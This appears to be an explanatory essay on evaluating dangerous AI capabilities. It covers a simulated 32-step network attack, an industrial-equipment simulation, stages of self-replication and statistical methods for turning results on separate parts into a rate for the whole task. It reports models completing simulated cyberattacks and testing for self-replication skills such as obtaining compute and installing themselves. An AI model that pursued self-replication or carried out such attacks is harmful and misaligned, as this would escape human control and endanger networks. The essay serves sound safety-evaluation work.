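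A model's average score across the stages can't show how close it is to the whole capability. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages will complete all four in about 13% of attempts, if the stages are independent. A model that scores 80% on three stages and zero on the last has the same average but will never finish. The Institute's results for separate stages are therefore more informative than an average. In 2025 the leading models did best at obtaining money and computers, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

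### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The Institute has also tested whether models can carry out a long cyberattack. Its earlier exercises mostly tested individual skills, so it built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. No model before April 2026 completed it, so a pass rate would not have distinguished those models, but the number of completed steps showed which ones got further.

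That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average. They account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, and the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. One possible explanation is an obstacle around the middle of the attack that stopped Opus 4.6 every time and Mythos Preview most of the time.

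Small errors spread across all the steps could produce similar averages, however. If each step succeeds with the same probability q, and a run ends at the first failure, the average number of completed steps is

$$q + q^2 + \dots + q^{32}$$

An average of 16 implies a q of about 95%, and a model with that q would finish about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, but a model with that q would do the same by chance about 9% of the time. To tell an obstacle from general unreliability, an evaluator would need to check whether most runs stopped at the same step.

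Some runs may also have stopped because they reached their limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as the Institute raised the token budget towards that limit, so a low step count doesn't always mean the model lacked a skill.

A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", shows how getting stuck on an early part of a test can hide whether a model could do a later part. The simulation is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, and Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. But the model got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary computer systems, so the Institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

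Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten by May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since a difference that large between two sets of ten runs would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because the model had not finished it before.

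Even a complete run doesn't demonstrate the full dangerous capability, because neither simulation has active defenders and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The Institute therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

### From the parts to the whole

Suppose a dangerous capability needs five parts and a model passes the test for each one 90% of the time. Its success rate on the whole depends on whether the failures tend to occur in the same attempts. If they always coincide, one attempt in ten fails and the model succeeds 90% of the time. If they never coincide, the five parts spoil 10% of attempts each, which leaves 50%. If they are independent, the rate is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For k parts with success rates p₁ to p_k, the limits are

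$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - (k-1)\right) \le P(\text{all } k \text{ parts succeed}) \le \min_i p_i$$

As the parts become less reliable, the lower limit falls faster than the upper one, and it reaches zero when each part succeeds 80% of the time:

| Success rate on each of five parts | Failures never coincide, as far as possible | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
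| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 60% | 0% | 8% | 60% |

These limits hold only if the model does each part as well within the whole task as in a separate test. It may do worse, because models sometimes fail to combine skills they have separately. It may also do better, because an agent on a real task can often notice a failed step and try again. With up to three independent tries at each part, a model with a 90% success rate per try would complete all five parts 99.5% of the time, which is above the upper limit in the table.

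Evaluators can get a better estimate by testing each part from the point where the previous one ends. The success rate on the whole is then

$$P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \times \dots$$

where each term is the chance of completing a stage after all the earlier ones have succeeded. The stages don't have to be independent, but the evaluator has to start each test from a situation like the one the agent would have reached by itself.

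*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 to test two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models for skills related to self-replication. They divided a task into four milestones and ran each model ten times from a prepared starting point at each one. Both models failed every time. The team estimated that the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was less than one in 2,700. An evaluator who ran only the whole task would need about 8,000 failures in a row to support a similar figure, although the two calculations use different kinds of statistical bound.

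This saves a lot of work, but the estimate can be too low. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that a prepared starting point may differ from the situation an agent would create for itself, and cites a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone estimates could understate success on the whole task. A low success rate per attempt may still be a concern if an agent can keep trying. At a rate of one success in 2,700 attempts, an agent would have about a 31% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

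### When a missing part rules out the whole

An evaluator can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability by showing that it lacks one necessary part. For example, if self-replication requires a model to install itself on another computer, and the model can't do that, then it can't replicate. This works even if the evaluator's list of parts is incomplete. But if the list is incomplete, the evaluator can't conclude that a model which passes every test on it has the whole capability.

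The argument works only if the evaluator shows that the part is missing. Ten failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and a better harness may eliminate the failure. In the Institute's cybersecurity tests, improving one model's instructions and tools raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points.

The evaluator also has to show that the component is necessary and that nothing can replace it. GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but writing them out gave it another way to reach the answer. A model whose developer has published its weights doesn't need to steal them to replicate. A person could rent a computer for a model that can't get one by itself, so the tests might correctly show that the model can't replicate alone even though it might be able to with human help.

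The evaluator should therefore say what help her claim excludes, then test the model with the most plausible kinds of help. She can also supply the missing part herself and let the model attempt the rest. If it fails, at least one other obstacle remains. If it succeeds, the safety argument depends entirely on the model lacking that part, and she should test for the part again whenever a new model or tool might provide it.
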